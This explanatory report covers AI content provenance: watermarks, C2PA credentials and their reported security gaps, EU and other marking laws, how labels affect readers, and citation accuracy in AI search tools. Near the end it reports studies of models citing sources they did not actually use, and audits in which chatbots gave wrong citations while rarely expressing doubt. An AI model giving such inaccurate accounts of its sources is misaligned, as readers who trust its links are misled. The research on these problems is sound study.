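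A fingerprint can do the same job for a picture without a watermark. Software computes it from the picture's visible features, so a resized copy gets the same fingerprint or a very similar one, whereas its cryptographic hash would change. But two different pictures, such as photographs of the bridge taken a second apart, can also have similar fingerprints, so C2PA recommends that a person check any match. Young and colleagues rule out fingerprints for high-confidence validation and warn of the cost of running them at scale, but find them useful for forensic work.

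The two layers can also contradict each other. Validators check the signature but not the watermark, and watermark detectors do not check the credential. Nemecek and colleagues showed that an image can pass both checks even when its credential presents it as human work and its watermark identifies it as AI-generated. This can happen without breaking any cryptography, because the standard does not require signers to declare that an AI made the content. The researchers then tested a simple joint check, which classified all 3,500 test images correctly. The result is encouraging, but all the images came from one model and carried one type of watermark.

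Contradictions can also arise innocently. If a newspaper uses an AI tool to remove a scratch from a genuine photograph of the bridge, the result may carry the same AI mark as a wholly invented scene. Young and colleagues suggest that validators show where the picture was edited, with thumbnails of the earlier versions. They also warn of "reversal" attacks, in which someone makes authentic media look synthetic or the reverse.

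### A security analysis finds the standard falls short

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, April 2026) found that the C2PA specifications fail to achieve their own security goals. The team, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, with one co-author from the US National Security Agency (NSA), calls the paper the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. The researchers examined version 2.2 of the standard, several validators and the programme that certifies products. They also used formal methods, describing the protocol mathematically to work out whether its participants can end up with different beliefs about what happened.

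According to the analysis, C2PA claims only two security properties: validators should detect any tampering with the credential and any change to the protected parts of the file. The researchers add three goals they consider essential for any such system: the signing tool and the validator should agree on the timestamp, all validators should reach the same verdict, and validators should detect a change anywhere in the file. They conclude that C2PA meets none of the five.

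The most serious weakness concerns stolen or misused keys. When a key is no longer safe, the certificate authority can revoke its certificate, but C2PA does not require validators to check for revocation. The photographer Adam Horshack demonstrated that a Nikon Z6 III camera could be made to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. More than six months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid. Another validator reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

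A credential's signature does not cover its timestamp, so someone can replace the timestamp undetected. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone left the GPS location outside the protected part of the file, and the researchers changed it without triggering an error in the validator they used. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

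C2PA does not seem to have replied publicly to this analysis, but it answered some of the points in earlier documents. It says a signing tool can record the certificate's status when it signs, and that credentials can then remain valid indefinitely, even after the certificate expires. But a status recorded at signing can't reflect a problem discovered later, as in Nikon's case. C2PA's argument about expiry is better, because a trusted timestamp proves that the signature was made while the certificate was still valid. C2PA acknowledges in its 2025 paper that a credential without a timestamp becomes invalid when the certificate expires, which could explain the Arizona failure.

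C2PA presents the certification programme as a way to hold manufacturers accountable, with third-party testing. Golaszewski and colleagues say that it relies largely on what companies report about their own products and involves no examination of how the products work. They note that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

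They advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence for now. In January 2025, the NSA and allied agencies were markedly more encouraging, telling organisations in the US Department of Defense's *Content Credentials* not to let the standard's immaturity deter them from starting. Organisations can follow both pieces of advice by adopting credentials without yet treating them as proof.

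The problems with revocation and timestamps do the most damage for press photographs, where a forged signature can make a fake look like the work of a trusted camera or news agency. They matter less for the generated bridge picture, because someone who wants to pass it off as real can remove the credential instead of forging OpenAI's signature.

### Which platforms read the marks

A mark helps people only if the platforms where they see images check for it. In March 2026 the online publication Indicator tested how social media platforms label AI-generated images and videos. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, reports that the results were mixed. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models. LinkedIn also labelled everything from Google, but nothing from Meta AI. Pinterest recognised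 Meta's images but missed Google's.

Platforms can fail to label AI-generated pictures because AI companies and platforms use different metadata formats. OpenAI and Google record that a picture is AI-generated in a C2PA credential, but they use different versions of the specification. Meta records it in ordinary, unsigned photo metadata. LinkedIn apparently reads only the credential and Instagram only the ordinary metadata. Pinterest reads both, but its software could not handle Google's more complex credentials. IPTC recommends that AI companies use both formats, which would help with labelling but add no security, because anyone can edit the unsigned metadata.

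Platforms also have a financial reason to discard credentials. Goedecke says that a credential adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to a file and that a picture sent through Facebook's messages arrives without one. At 100 kilobytes each, the credentials for a billion pictures would take up 100 terabytes. He expects that preserving credentials will probably require more regulation.

Credentials are still very rare on news sites. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that a crawl up to July 2026 found them in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22 per cent. Thirteen were valid, one had expired, and one was in an image that had changed after signing, which typically happens when a delivery network recompresses a file. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two. The four signed by IPTC match the number found on IPTC's own website, so the count for everybody else is probably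 11.

No camera maker or news agency appears among the signers. An Adobe credential could contain an earlier camera credential as an ingredient, but at most three pictures could have such a history. The crawl may miss credentials that a newsroom kept internally and removed before publication. Even so, 0.22 per cent is a tiny share for a standard backed by more than 6,000 members and affiliates, according to Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*. *Content Credentials* (Wersényi, 2026) likewise finds that only a few devices and applications have implemented the technology.

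Not all AI companies have adopted marks either. A survey of image generators by Rijsbosch and colleagues, cited by Nemecek and colleagues, found that 38 per cent had adequate watermarking and 18 per cent used C2PA-style labelling. The survey predates OpenAI's adoption of SynthID and the EU's marking rules, so the shares may be higher now.

### What a missing credential means

At present, the lack of a credential is no reason to suspect that a picture is AI-generated. Suppose, for illustration, that 900 of 1,000 pictures online are photographs and 100 are AI-generated. About two in a thousand photographs carry a credential, roughly the rate in IPTC's crawl, and 30 per cent of the AI pictures still have theirs. That leaves 898 photographs and 70 AI pictures without a credential. A picture from this group has about a 7 per cent chance of being AI-generated, slightly lower than the 10 per cent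 for all 1,000 pictures.

The result changes if credentials become normal for photographs. If 90 per cent of the photographs had one, only 90 would lack it, and the chance that a picture without a credential came from an AI would be 70 in 160, or about 44 per cent. This is why Goedecke argues that credentials will help only once nearly everything carries them. Until then, a valid credential can support a particular photograph, but a missing one is almost no evidence of whether a picture came from an AI.

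A missing watermark is also weak evidence that a picture was not AI-generated. Google's detector covers four companies, and a picture may have been made by another company's model or before its maker adopted the watermark. Google's page for the detector describes it as "not a general AI detector". A negative result is much stronger evidence if we already know that the picture is recent, lightly edited, and either from a Google model or not AI-generated, but readers rarely know this.

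Treating unsigned pictures as suspect would also be unfair to people with older phones or cheaper cameras, including many eyewitnesses, whose pictures are often the only record of an event. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* finds that the absence of C2PA data can already count against content in systems that use the standard to assess trust. Young and colleagues want the industry to work on display choices and media literacy so that people don't dismiss authentic pictures for lacking provenance.

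### Names and places in the record

A detailed history of a picture can also reveal who made it. Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker wants to anonymously give reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing. Her editing software supports C2PA because her distributors require it, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. If the software puts those details into the credential, the footage could identify her, even though she never used AI. WITNESS generally supports transparency rules for AI but objects to careless implementation.

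C2PA says provenance is voluntary. Its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, strongly encourages software makers to let creators control whether certain information goes into the record. The core standard does not require a person's name, and the signature can belong to a program or a device. Users can also redact some assertions, including location, before they publish.

These protections depend on the people who build the software and those who require its use. The filmmaker can't really opt out if her distributors insist on credentials, and encouragement does not bind a company that wants to collect names. Redaction can't remove some assertions, and C2PA's own assessment of possible harms, quoted by the World Privacy Forum, acknowledges that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases. An earlier copy of the file or a record in a repository might still contain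 it. The assessment also mentions possible misuse by governments.

Privacy concerns also led to two of the security weaknesses. C2PA made revocation checks optional because the only method it allows is a live query about a certificate, which can reveal to the certificate authority what someone is checking. It lets devices leave the location unprotected so that users can delete it without invalidating the signature. Golaszewski and colleagues think neither compromise is necessary. Validators could download a complete list of revoked certificates and search it privately, which C2PA currently forbids. Additional signatures could let users remove a location without letting anyone insert a false one.

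## Laws that require AI output to be marked and labelled

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for disclosure between providers and deployers. A provider, which develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. A deployer, which uses the system in its professional work, must tell people when certain content came from AI. If a newspaper generates a picture of a closed bridge with ChatGPT and publishes it on its website, OpenAI is responsible for the hidden mark and the newspaper for a visible label.

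Both duties are in Article 50 of the Act. It also requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious, and requires companies to tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets each duty. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a definitive interpretation.

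The rules also cover companies outside the EU if they offer their systems there or intend people there to see the output. Some companies may be providers without realising it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns that a business building another company's model into its own branded chatbot is very likely the provider of that chatbot.

### What providers have to mark

The marking duty applies to text, images, audio and video, including work that a person and an AI made together. It does not cover source code, and this exclusion can extend to comments in the code, so the dispute about how well code holds a watermark matters little under EU law. The duty also does not cover captions, messages that only machines read, or a model's intermediate reasoning.

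Standard editing is exempt from marking, and so are changes that leave the substance of the input intact. The European Commission's examples of exempt changes include translating a text and adding colour to a black-and-white photograph. Summarising a text requires a mark, as does removing a person from a photograph if that changes its meaning. Providers may mark more than the law requires. Anthropic applies its watermark at the level of the model, so the mark can also appear in exempt translations.

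Besides marking its output, the provider must give people who may come across it a way to detect the mark, with a result they can understand. Its methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible. Providers do not have to use techniques that are still experimental, and regulators can take costs into account, but technical feasibility does not depend on how much money or staff a particular company has.

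The mark is meant to show how the content was made, and the Commission says providers should not process information about the content's creator for this purpose. C2PA only encourages software makers to let creators control such information.

### What deployers have to label

The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or manipulated image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist. The bridge picture would therefore count even if it matched no real bridge, as long as readers might take it for a photograph, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not. The deployer's intentions don't affect whether something counts as a deepfake. Films, satire and other evidently creative works need only a disclosure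 that doesn't spoil them.

People must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, so the newspaper can't rely on OpenAI's invisible mark.

The rule for text is much narrower. A deployer has to label AI-generated text only if it publishes the text to inform the public about a matter of public interest. The chatbot's answer about the bridge is not published if only the person who asked can see it. If the newspaper posted the same 150 words as a news item, the duty would apply.

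The duty to label the text would not apply if a person had reviewed it and somebody held editorial responsibility for it. The review must cover the substance and include at least a fact-check, so correcting the spelling is not enough. The exemption lapses if an AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes that companies following the EU's Code of Practice must document how they organise reviews, but need not record each one. Barnes & Thornburg still advises keeping evidence of reviews, because a company may find it hard to rely on an undocumented one later.

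The exemption is reasonable if the aim is accuracy, since an editor who has checked an article is responsible for it whoever drafted it. But it also means that readers can't use the labels to tell which articles an AI wrote, because a newspaper could generate every article with AI and publish them all unlabelled as long as its editors had checked them.

Private individuals have no duty to label either. The Commission gives the example of a person who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. The provider still has to mark the file. A platform that merely distributes the deepfake is not a deployer, and the Commission can only encourage it to preserve the marks.

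### Dates, fines and enforcement

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Only the marking duty had a grace period, which gave providers of systems already on the EU market until 2 December to comply. Images generated before August need no label, but text generated before then does if the deployer publishes it later and no exemption applies.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. Some Chinese news reports gave the maximum as 7 per cent, but *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, corrects this. The 7 per cent rate applies to a separate ban that also took effect on 2 December.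 Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) explains that this ban covers AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

Enforcement has barely begun, and no authority seems to have announced a fine for a missing mark or label by early December. The Commission's AI Office supervises providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and national authorities supervise most others. Poland's authority started work on 28 October, and 凤凰网科技 describes it as the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up. It can inspect companies, order them to fix or switch off a system, and fine them. The European AI Board, which brings together the member states, had enforcement priorities and the new transparency duties on its agenda when it met on 17 September, according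 to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026).

### The Code of Practice

Article 50 doesn't prescribe particular techniques. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, is much more specific. Signing the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the law, but regulators will mainly check whether signatories follow it, and may reduce their fines if they do. Other companies have to justify their own methods, for example by comparing them with the Code's, so the Code is likely to influence them too.

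About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission counted 266 on 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list. The deployers include Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania.

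Signatories have to mark images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. The drafters chose this limit because current methods reach a basic level of reliability at that length, and they expect the limit to fall. The bridge answer is roughly 200 tokens long, which puts it right at the limit.

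Companies may also log their outputs or store fingerprints of them, but this can't replace the other marks. A company that keeps logs must let users control what is logged and how long it is kept. This partly addresses Aaronson's privacy worry about lookup services.

The Code sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum false positive rate. Signatories have to demonstrate "low error rates", and can use their own benchmarks until regulators recognise common ones. Marks should survive ordinary changes, such as replacing words, paraphrasing, and translating a text into another language and back, but only as far as is technically feasible. The sharp drop in detection of OpenAI's text watermark after editing could therefore be acceptable if no available method did much better, but a regulator would struggle to establish this without a common benchmark.

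By 2 February 2027, signatories also have to make their watermark detectors work together. They can choose between:

- a standard interface that passes a query to the right detectors
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use
- a shared detector that other signatories can join
- another method that works comparably well.

The choice between an interface and a signpost affects false positives as well as convenience. If an interface sends a student's essay to several companies' detectors, each detector adds to the chance that the essay is wrongly flagged. A signpost could direct the essay to a single detector, but in plain text the signpost might have to be a statistical mark, which would have errors of its own.

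### Who can use the detectors

The European Commission's Code requires detectors to be free, with one exception. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users and high running costs may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but never regulators, journalists, researchers, schools or civil society groups. The general public must have access to the detector if they may see the content.

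Anthropic and OpenAI both offer this for files. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* runs in the browser, so the file never leaves the user's device, but it reads only Content Credentials. Anthropic describes no watermark for the pixels of its image files, so a screenshot of one would contain nothing to detect. It is unclear how this fits the Code's requirement of two layers. OpenAI's checker looks for both Content Credentials and SynthID watermarks in images, audio and PDFs, but users have to upload the file. Under the Code, a company that receives files this way must delete them immediately after the check.

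Because detectors for free-form text are less reliable and may mislead people, the Code lets companies restrict them to verified experts with a legitimate need. Anthropic and OpenAI both do so. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational institutions, and for selected businesses that have to check their own Claude output. OpenAI limits its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations.

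A university can therefore apply to test a student's essay, but the student can't run the same test. However, the Code requires detectors to provide, on request, a signed record of a result that includes a hash of the text and the time of the check. A student could at least ask the university for this record and confirm that the right essay was tested.

The EU has partly addressed Gruber's objection that only the companies could check their watermarks. Some outsiders can now check them, but most people whose text carries a mark still can't. Restricting access is defensible for now because people easily misread a positive result, although experts get the same false positives as everyone else. The Code requires the restriction to end once more reliable detectors are established.

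### Marking laws outside the EU

California, China and India have marking laws too, but they differ in whom they bind and whether they cover text:

| | EU | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | August 2026 | August 2026 | September 2025 | February 2026 |
| Who must act | Providers and professional deployers | Providers with over 1 million monthly users | Providers, platforms and users | Services that offer AI tools, and large platforms |
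| Hidden mark | Yes | Yes | Yes, in metadata | Yes, where feasible |
| Visible notice | Deepfakes and some text | Optional for the user | Content that could mislead the public | Realistic audio and visual content |
| Plain text | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover | $5,000 per violation per day | Set by other laws | Possible loss of immunity for users' posts |

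California's AI Transparency Act does not cover text, so Barnes & Thornburg concludes that it did not cause Anthropic to introduce its text watermark. Under the Act, each day of a violation counts separately, so a violation lasting 30 days could cost $150,000. The US has no general federal duty to disclose AI-generated content, but the Federal Trade Commission's rule against fake reviews applies to AI-written reviews attributed to people who don't exist.

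China's labelling measures give platforms the most responsibility. A platform must check a file's metadata for the hidden record and tell viewers if it finds one. If there is no record but the platform detects other traces of AI generation, it must label the content as suspected AI. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it. They can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then log who received it and keep that log for at least six months.

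India's rules also require large social media platforms to ask users whether an upload is AI-generated and to check the answer by technical means. A 2025 draft would have required visible labels to cover at least a tenth of an image, but the government dropped that requirement from the final version.

### What labels do to readers

The Code offers deployers a free EU icon built around the letters "AI". It comes in three versions, one for fully generated content, one for modified content, and a basic one that can be clicked for further details. Freshfields reports that tests in several EU countries found versions with an explicit word such as "modified" more noticeable and clearer. An earlier draft would have required deployers to distinguish between "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" content, but the final Code makes this optional.

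A noticeable label can still mislead readers. The Code's drafters want it to tell people where content came from, and explicitly not whether the content is trustworthy, but readers confuse the two. In 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published two experiments in which nearly 5,000 people in the US and Britain judged news headlines. An "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. People tended to assume that an AI had written the whole article without supervision, which is a fair guess under the EU's rules, since reviewed articles need no label.

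Labels may not make AI-written arguments less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy that were labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or left unlabelled. The arguments shifted opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although most participants believed them. This need not mean that the labels failed, because an argument can be good even if an AI wrote it.

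The effect on unlabelled content could be more harmful. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed people a mix of true and false headlines, with warnings on some of the false ones. These people judged the false headlines without warnings to be more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. They apparently took a missing warning as a sign that someone had checked the headline. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified.

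That experiment tested fact-checkers' warnings, and AI labels may work differently. But the same inference would be at least as misleading here, because so much AI content can lawfully appear without a label. If most generated pictures on a news site carry the EU icon, a fake without one could look more like a photograph. Pennycook's second result suggests that labelling genuine photographs as genuine could help, which Content Credentials could do if they became common.

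### Open models and determined deceivers

The most common objection to marking laws is that the people who do the most harm will evade them. Someone who wants to fake a photo of a collapsed bridge can download an open-weight image model, whose parameters are public, and run it on their own computer. A separate step in the software often adds the watermark, and the user can delete that step.

EU marking and labelling rules have gaps. Open-source AI systems must mark their output like any others, but this duty does not cover a model published as a component for others to build on. The European Commission only encourages developers of such models to build in marks. The Commission's Code requires other providers to forbid users from removing metadata marks, but open-source providers need only advise against it in their documentation. The labelling duty also does not apply to people using AI for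 purely private purposes.

Anyone who turns an open model into a product becomes a provider and has to mark its output. Signatories of the Code may not sell or promote tools for removing marks. Laws against fraud, defamation and sexual abuse material still apply to harmful content even when it is labelled. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to reduce the risks their services create, and one measure it lists is prominent marking of realistic fakes, however they were made.

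These answers do little about the person with the home computer until the fake reaches a big platform. Marking laws are likely to work better on people who have no strong reason to hide anything, such as an advertising agency, or a user who posts a generated picture as a joke before others share it as news. If Mowshowitz is right that most people won't bother to remove a mark, the laws could cover a large share of AI content, though not the most carefully planned deceptions.

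To close part of the gap, California passed an amendment in 2025 that bars websites hosting AI systems for download from knowingly offering ones that fail to add the required hidden marks, starting in January 2027. China and India rely on platforms to catch unmarked fakes. This requires forensic detectors that recognise AI content without a watermark, which were judged too immature to meet the Act's standards when the EU's Code was drafted.

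## Citations to the documents an answer used

The two links in the chatbot's answer about the bridge might help a reader find out whether repairs will really take a month, because anyone can compare the answer with the linked articles. A watermark on the answer doesn't help with this. It is harder to tell whether the links also show where the answer came from, because that depends on how the system chose them.

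### How an answer gets its links

Retrieval copies passages from documents into the model's input before the model writes its answer. In some systems, the model writes the search queries itself and can search again if the results are poor. To produce links, the software also gives each passage an ID and instructs the model to cite passages by ID. The model then writes a passage's ID after each sentence, and the software turns the IDs into links.

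*CITECHOICE* (2026) tests how the presentation of documents affects which ones a model cites. It gives the model typical instructions, which are to use only the pages provided and to cite every factual sentence. But the model predicts a passage's ID as it does any other token, and nothing in this procedure guarantees that it relied on the passage whose ID it writes.

Other systems add citations after the model has answered. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved documents.) In one, the model answers from its parameters alone, and a separate search then looks for documents that agree. In the other, the model has retrieved documents in its input, but a new search picks the citations without regard to those documents. The paper calls both methods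 unfaithful by design, because the citations can't reflect how the model arrived at its answer. Citations that the model writes along with the answer are, according to the paper, more likely to be faithful, but not certain to be.

### Citation precision and recall

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of how well an answer cites its sources. Citation recall is the share of the answer's sentences that are fully supported by their citations. A sentence without a citation counts as unsupported, even if it is common knowledge. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. A citation that supports only part of its sentence counts if the sentence's citations fully support it together but none does alone.

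Suppose the chatbot gives this four-sentence answer:

| Sentence | Cited article | What the article contains | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city closed the harbour bridge on Tuesday. | Newspaper, agency | Both report the closure | Yes |
| Inspectors found cracks in two steel supports, and repairs will take a month. | Newspaper, agency | The newspaper has only the cracks, the agency only the repair time | Yes, together |
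| A ferry will run until the bridge reopens. | Agency | Nothing about a ferry | No |
| The bridge opened in 1962. | None | – | No |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50 per cent. Four of the five citations count, so precision is 80 per cent.

A system can easily score well on precision or recall alone. If it cited every page on the web for every sentence, its recall would be high but its precision would be very low. If it cited only the newspaper, and only for the first sentence, its precision would be 100 per cent but its recall would be 25 per cent.

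Neither measure tests whether the cited page is right. If the newspaper had miscounted the cracked supports, the second sentence would be wrong but still fully supported.

### What audits of AI search have found

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that wrote answers with links: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Thirty-four people helped to judge the answers. On average, citation recall was 51.5 per cent and citation precision was 74.5 per cent. Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers suspect this is because some engines copied closely from the pages they cited, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant.

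CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a February 2025 test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but expressed doubt only 15 times. Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages.

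The task was fairly easy, because the researchers had chosen excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace to the original within the first three results. But few people use a chatbot to find the source of an excerpt. The tools often failed to identify a given text, which is different from failing to support their own answers. The researchers also ran each query only once, and a second run could well have given different results.

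The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC tested more ordinary use in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, according to DW (2025). They found significant problems with sourcing in 31 per cent of the answers, with accuracy in 20 per cent and with missing context in 14 per cent.

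Gemini accounts for much of the overall rate of significant sourcing problems. It had them in 72 per cent of its answers, compared with 24 per cent for ChatGPT and 15 per cent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average is about 18 per cent. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42 per cent of its answers. It also often credited a broadcaster by name while linking to a different source or giving no link. The EBU thinks the wording of the questions may have contributed to this, because each one asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's reporting where possible.

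The journalists also found problems that neither precision nor recall would capture well. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the name "Gulf of America" but referred to only three. The others included an article about first-class train seats and one about a mumps outbreak. Several assistants presented satire as fact. Perplexity also concluded that, according to the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB, Elon Musk had not given a Nazi salute, but GPB had not reported on whether he had.

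In the BBC's part of the study, 37 per cent of answers had a significant problem of some kind, down from 51 per cent in a similar test the BBC had published in February 2025.

#### Google's AI Overviews

For the *New York Times*, the AI start-up Oumi examined AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports on 1,609 factual questions that Google answered with its Gemini 3 model. About 91 per cent of the overviews gave the right answer, but only 39 per cent gave the right answer and cited sources that supported every claim. The cited sources supported 67 per cent of the 4,876 individual claims.

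Oumi also compared Gemini 3 with its predecessor on 158 questions. Correct answers rose from 89 to 94 per cent, while answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52 to 38 per cent. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes this as a rise from 37 to 56 per cent in the share of correct answers that the sources couldn't verify. Those percentages are shares of all 158 overviews, and the shares of correct answers would be about 42 and 60 per cent.

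Google says the study has "serious holes" and objects that its questions come from an OpenAI test that contains errors and doesn't resemble real searches. The objection applies more to the 91 per cent figure than to the 67 per cent figure, because an error in the answer key doesn't affect whether a page supports a claim. Oumi used its own AI model to judge support, and has a commercial interest in showing that such tools are useful. A person checked that model on only 25 correct overviews and found few errors.

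A more serious weakness is that Oumi compared each claim only with the text fragment that Google's link pointed to, and the missing support might have been further down the page. The 67 per cent is therefore probably a low estimate of what the cited pages support, though a fair one of what readers see when they click. It also isn't evidence that citations have got worse since 2023, because Liu and colleagues counted citations and whole sentences that year instead of individual claims, and asked different questions.

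#### Research agents

Tools that search for many minutes and then write a long report seem to do better on some tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 100 PhD-level tasks in which the cited page supported the claim in 78 per cent of cases for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 per cent for Claude with search. On another benchmark, built from real Perplexity requests, the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality.

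These tools can also lose track of a source. In some of them, one AI agent reads the pages and takes notes, and another turns the notes into a report. The error categories in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) include claims based on notes that lack citations, and claims whose citations appear in the notes but not in the report. In both cases the claim may be well founded, but the reader can't check it.

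A full check would trace a claim to its citation, then to the passage in the source, and then assess the source's reliability. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, finds no benchmark that covers all these steps.

Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click the links in its answers. Most people therefore treat a link as a sign of reliability without opening it, so it matters more that the links are right.

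### A correct citation the model did not use

Suppose the chatbot adds a link to its sentence about 1962, and the article confirms the date. Precision and recall both improve. But the bridge's history was probably in the training data, so the model may have produced the date from its parameters and then cited an article that happened to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They define a citation as faithful if it meets three conditions:

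- The document was among those the system retrieved.
- It supports the statement.
- It causally affected the statement.

A citation is unfaithful if the model didn't use the cited document to produce its answer. This doesn't harm a reader who only wants to know when a bridge opened, as long as the cited article confirms the date. Faithfulness matters more when the answer is hard to check. A lawyer who sees a link to a 60-page judgment may assume that the model worked from the judgment and accounted for its exceptions, when it actually repeated a general rule from its training. Faithfulness also matters to a publisher who expects payment for articles that a chatbot uses, and to an engineer who has to decide whether a mistake came from the search results or the model.

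#### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents. They gave it questions from Google users, each with five retrieved Wikipedia passages. From each answer they took a short cited phrase, typically two to four tokens long, appended it to a different passage, and ran the model again. Adding a phrase such as "Emperor penguin" to the end of an unrelated text doesn't make the text evidence about penguins, so they reasoned that a model that cited the text was matching words.

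When they added the phrase to a random document, the model cited that document for the phrase in 12 per cent of cases. It did so in 57 per cent of cases when the document was one it had identified as relevant but had not cited, and in 55 per cent when it had already cited the document for something else. They report in their abstract that up to 57 per cent of citations lack faithfulness, but that is the highest of the three figures and comes from a single model.

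*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeats the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and adds a comparison without the planted words. In one example, the model correctly answers that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cites an article about Ledger. When the researchers add "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gives the same answer but cites the summary, even though the Ledger article is still there.

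The model cited retrieved passages that it had not initially cited in 9 to 15 per cent of cases once they contained the planted words, on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3 per cent on a set based on web pages. Without the planted words the rate was zero by design, because the researchers had the model always choose the most likely token, so the same input gave the same answer.

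Passages that the model had already cited for another sentence show why the comparison is necessary. With the planted words, the model cited these passages somewhere in its new answer in 79 to 90 per cent of cases. Without the planted words, it cited them in 100 per cent, because the researchers had picked passages that the model was already citing. A meaningful count includes only citations attached to the sentence in question.

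The gap between 57 per cent and 9 to 15 per cent has several possible causes. Wallat and colleagues counted only cases in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63 to 70 per cent of the time. As a share of all cases, their figure would be 36 to 40 per cent, still far above the newer result. Command R+ drafts its answer without citations and then rewrites it with them, which may make it more likely to match words. The two models also differ in size and training.

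Both results show how often a few stray words can attract a citation, but they don't directly measure how many citations are unfaithful. A model might have used the Ledger article to find the answer and then written the wrong passage's ID. A citation that doesn't change when the words are added can also be unfaithful, if the model took the answer from its parameters and the original article was still the closest match. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added words don't change how the model reaches its answer, and that only examining the model's internals could confirm this.

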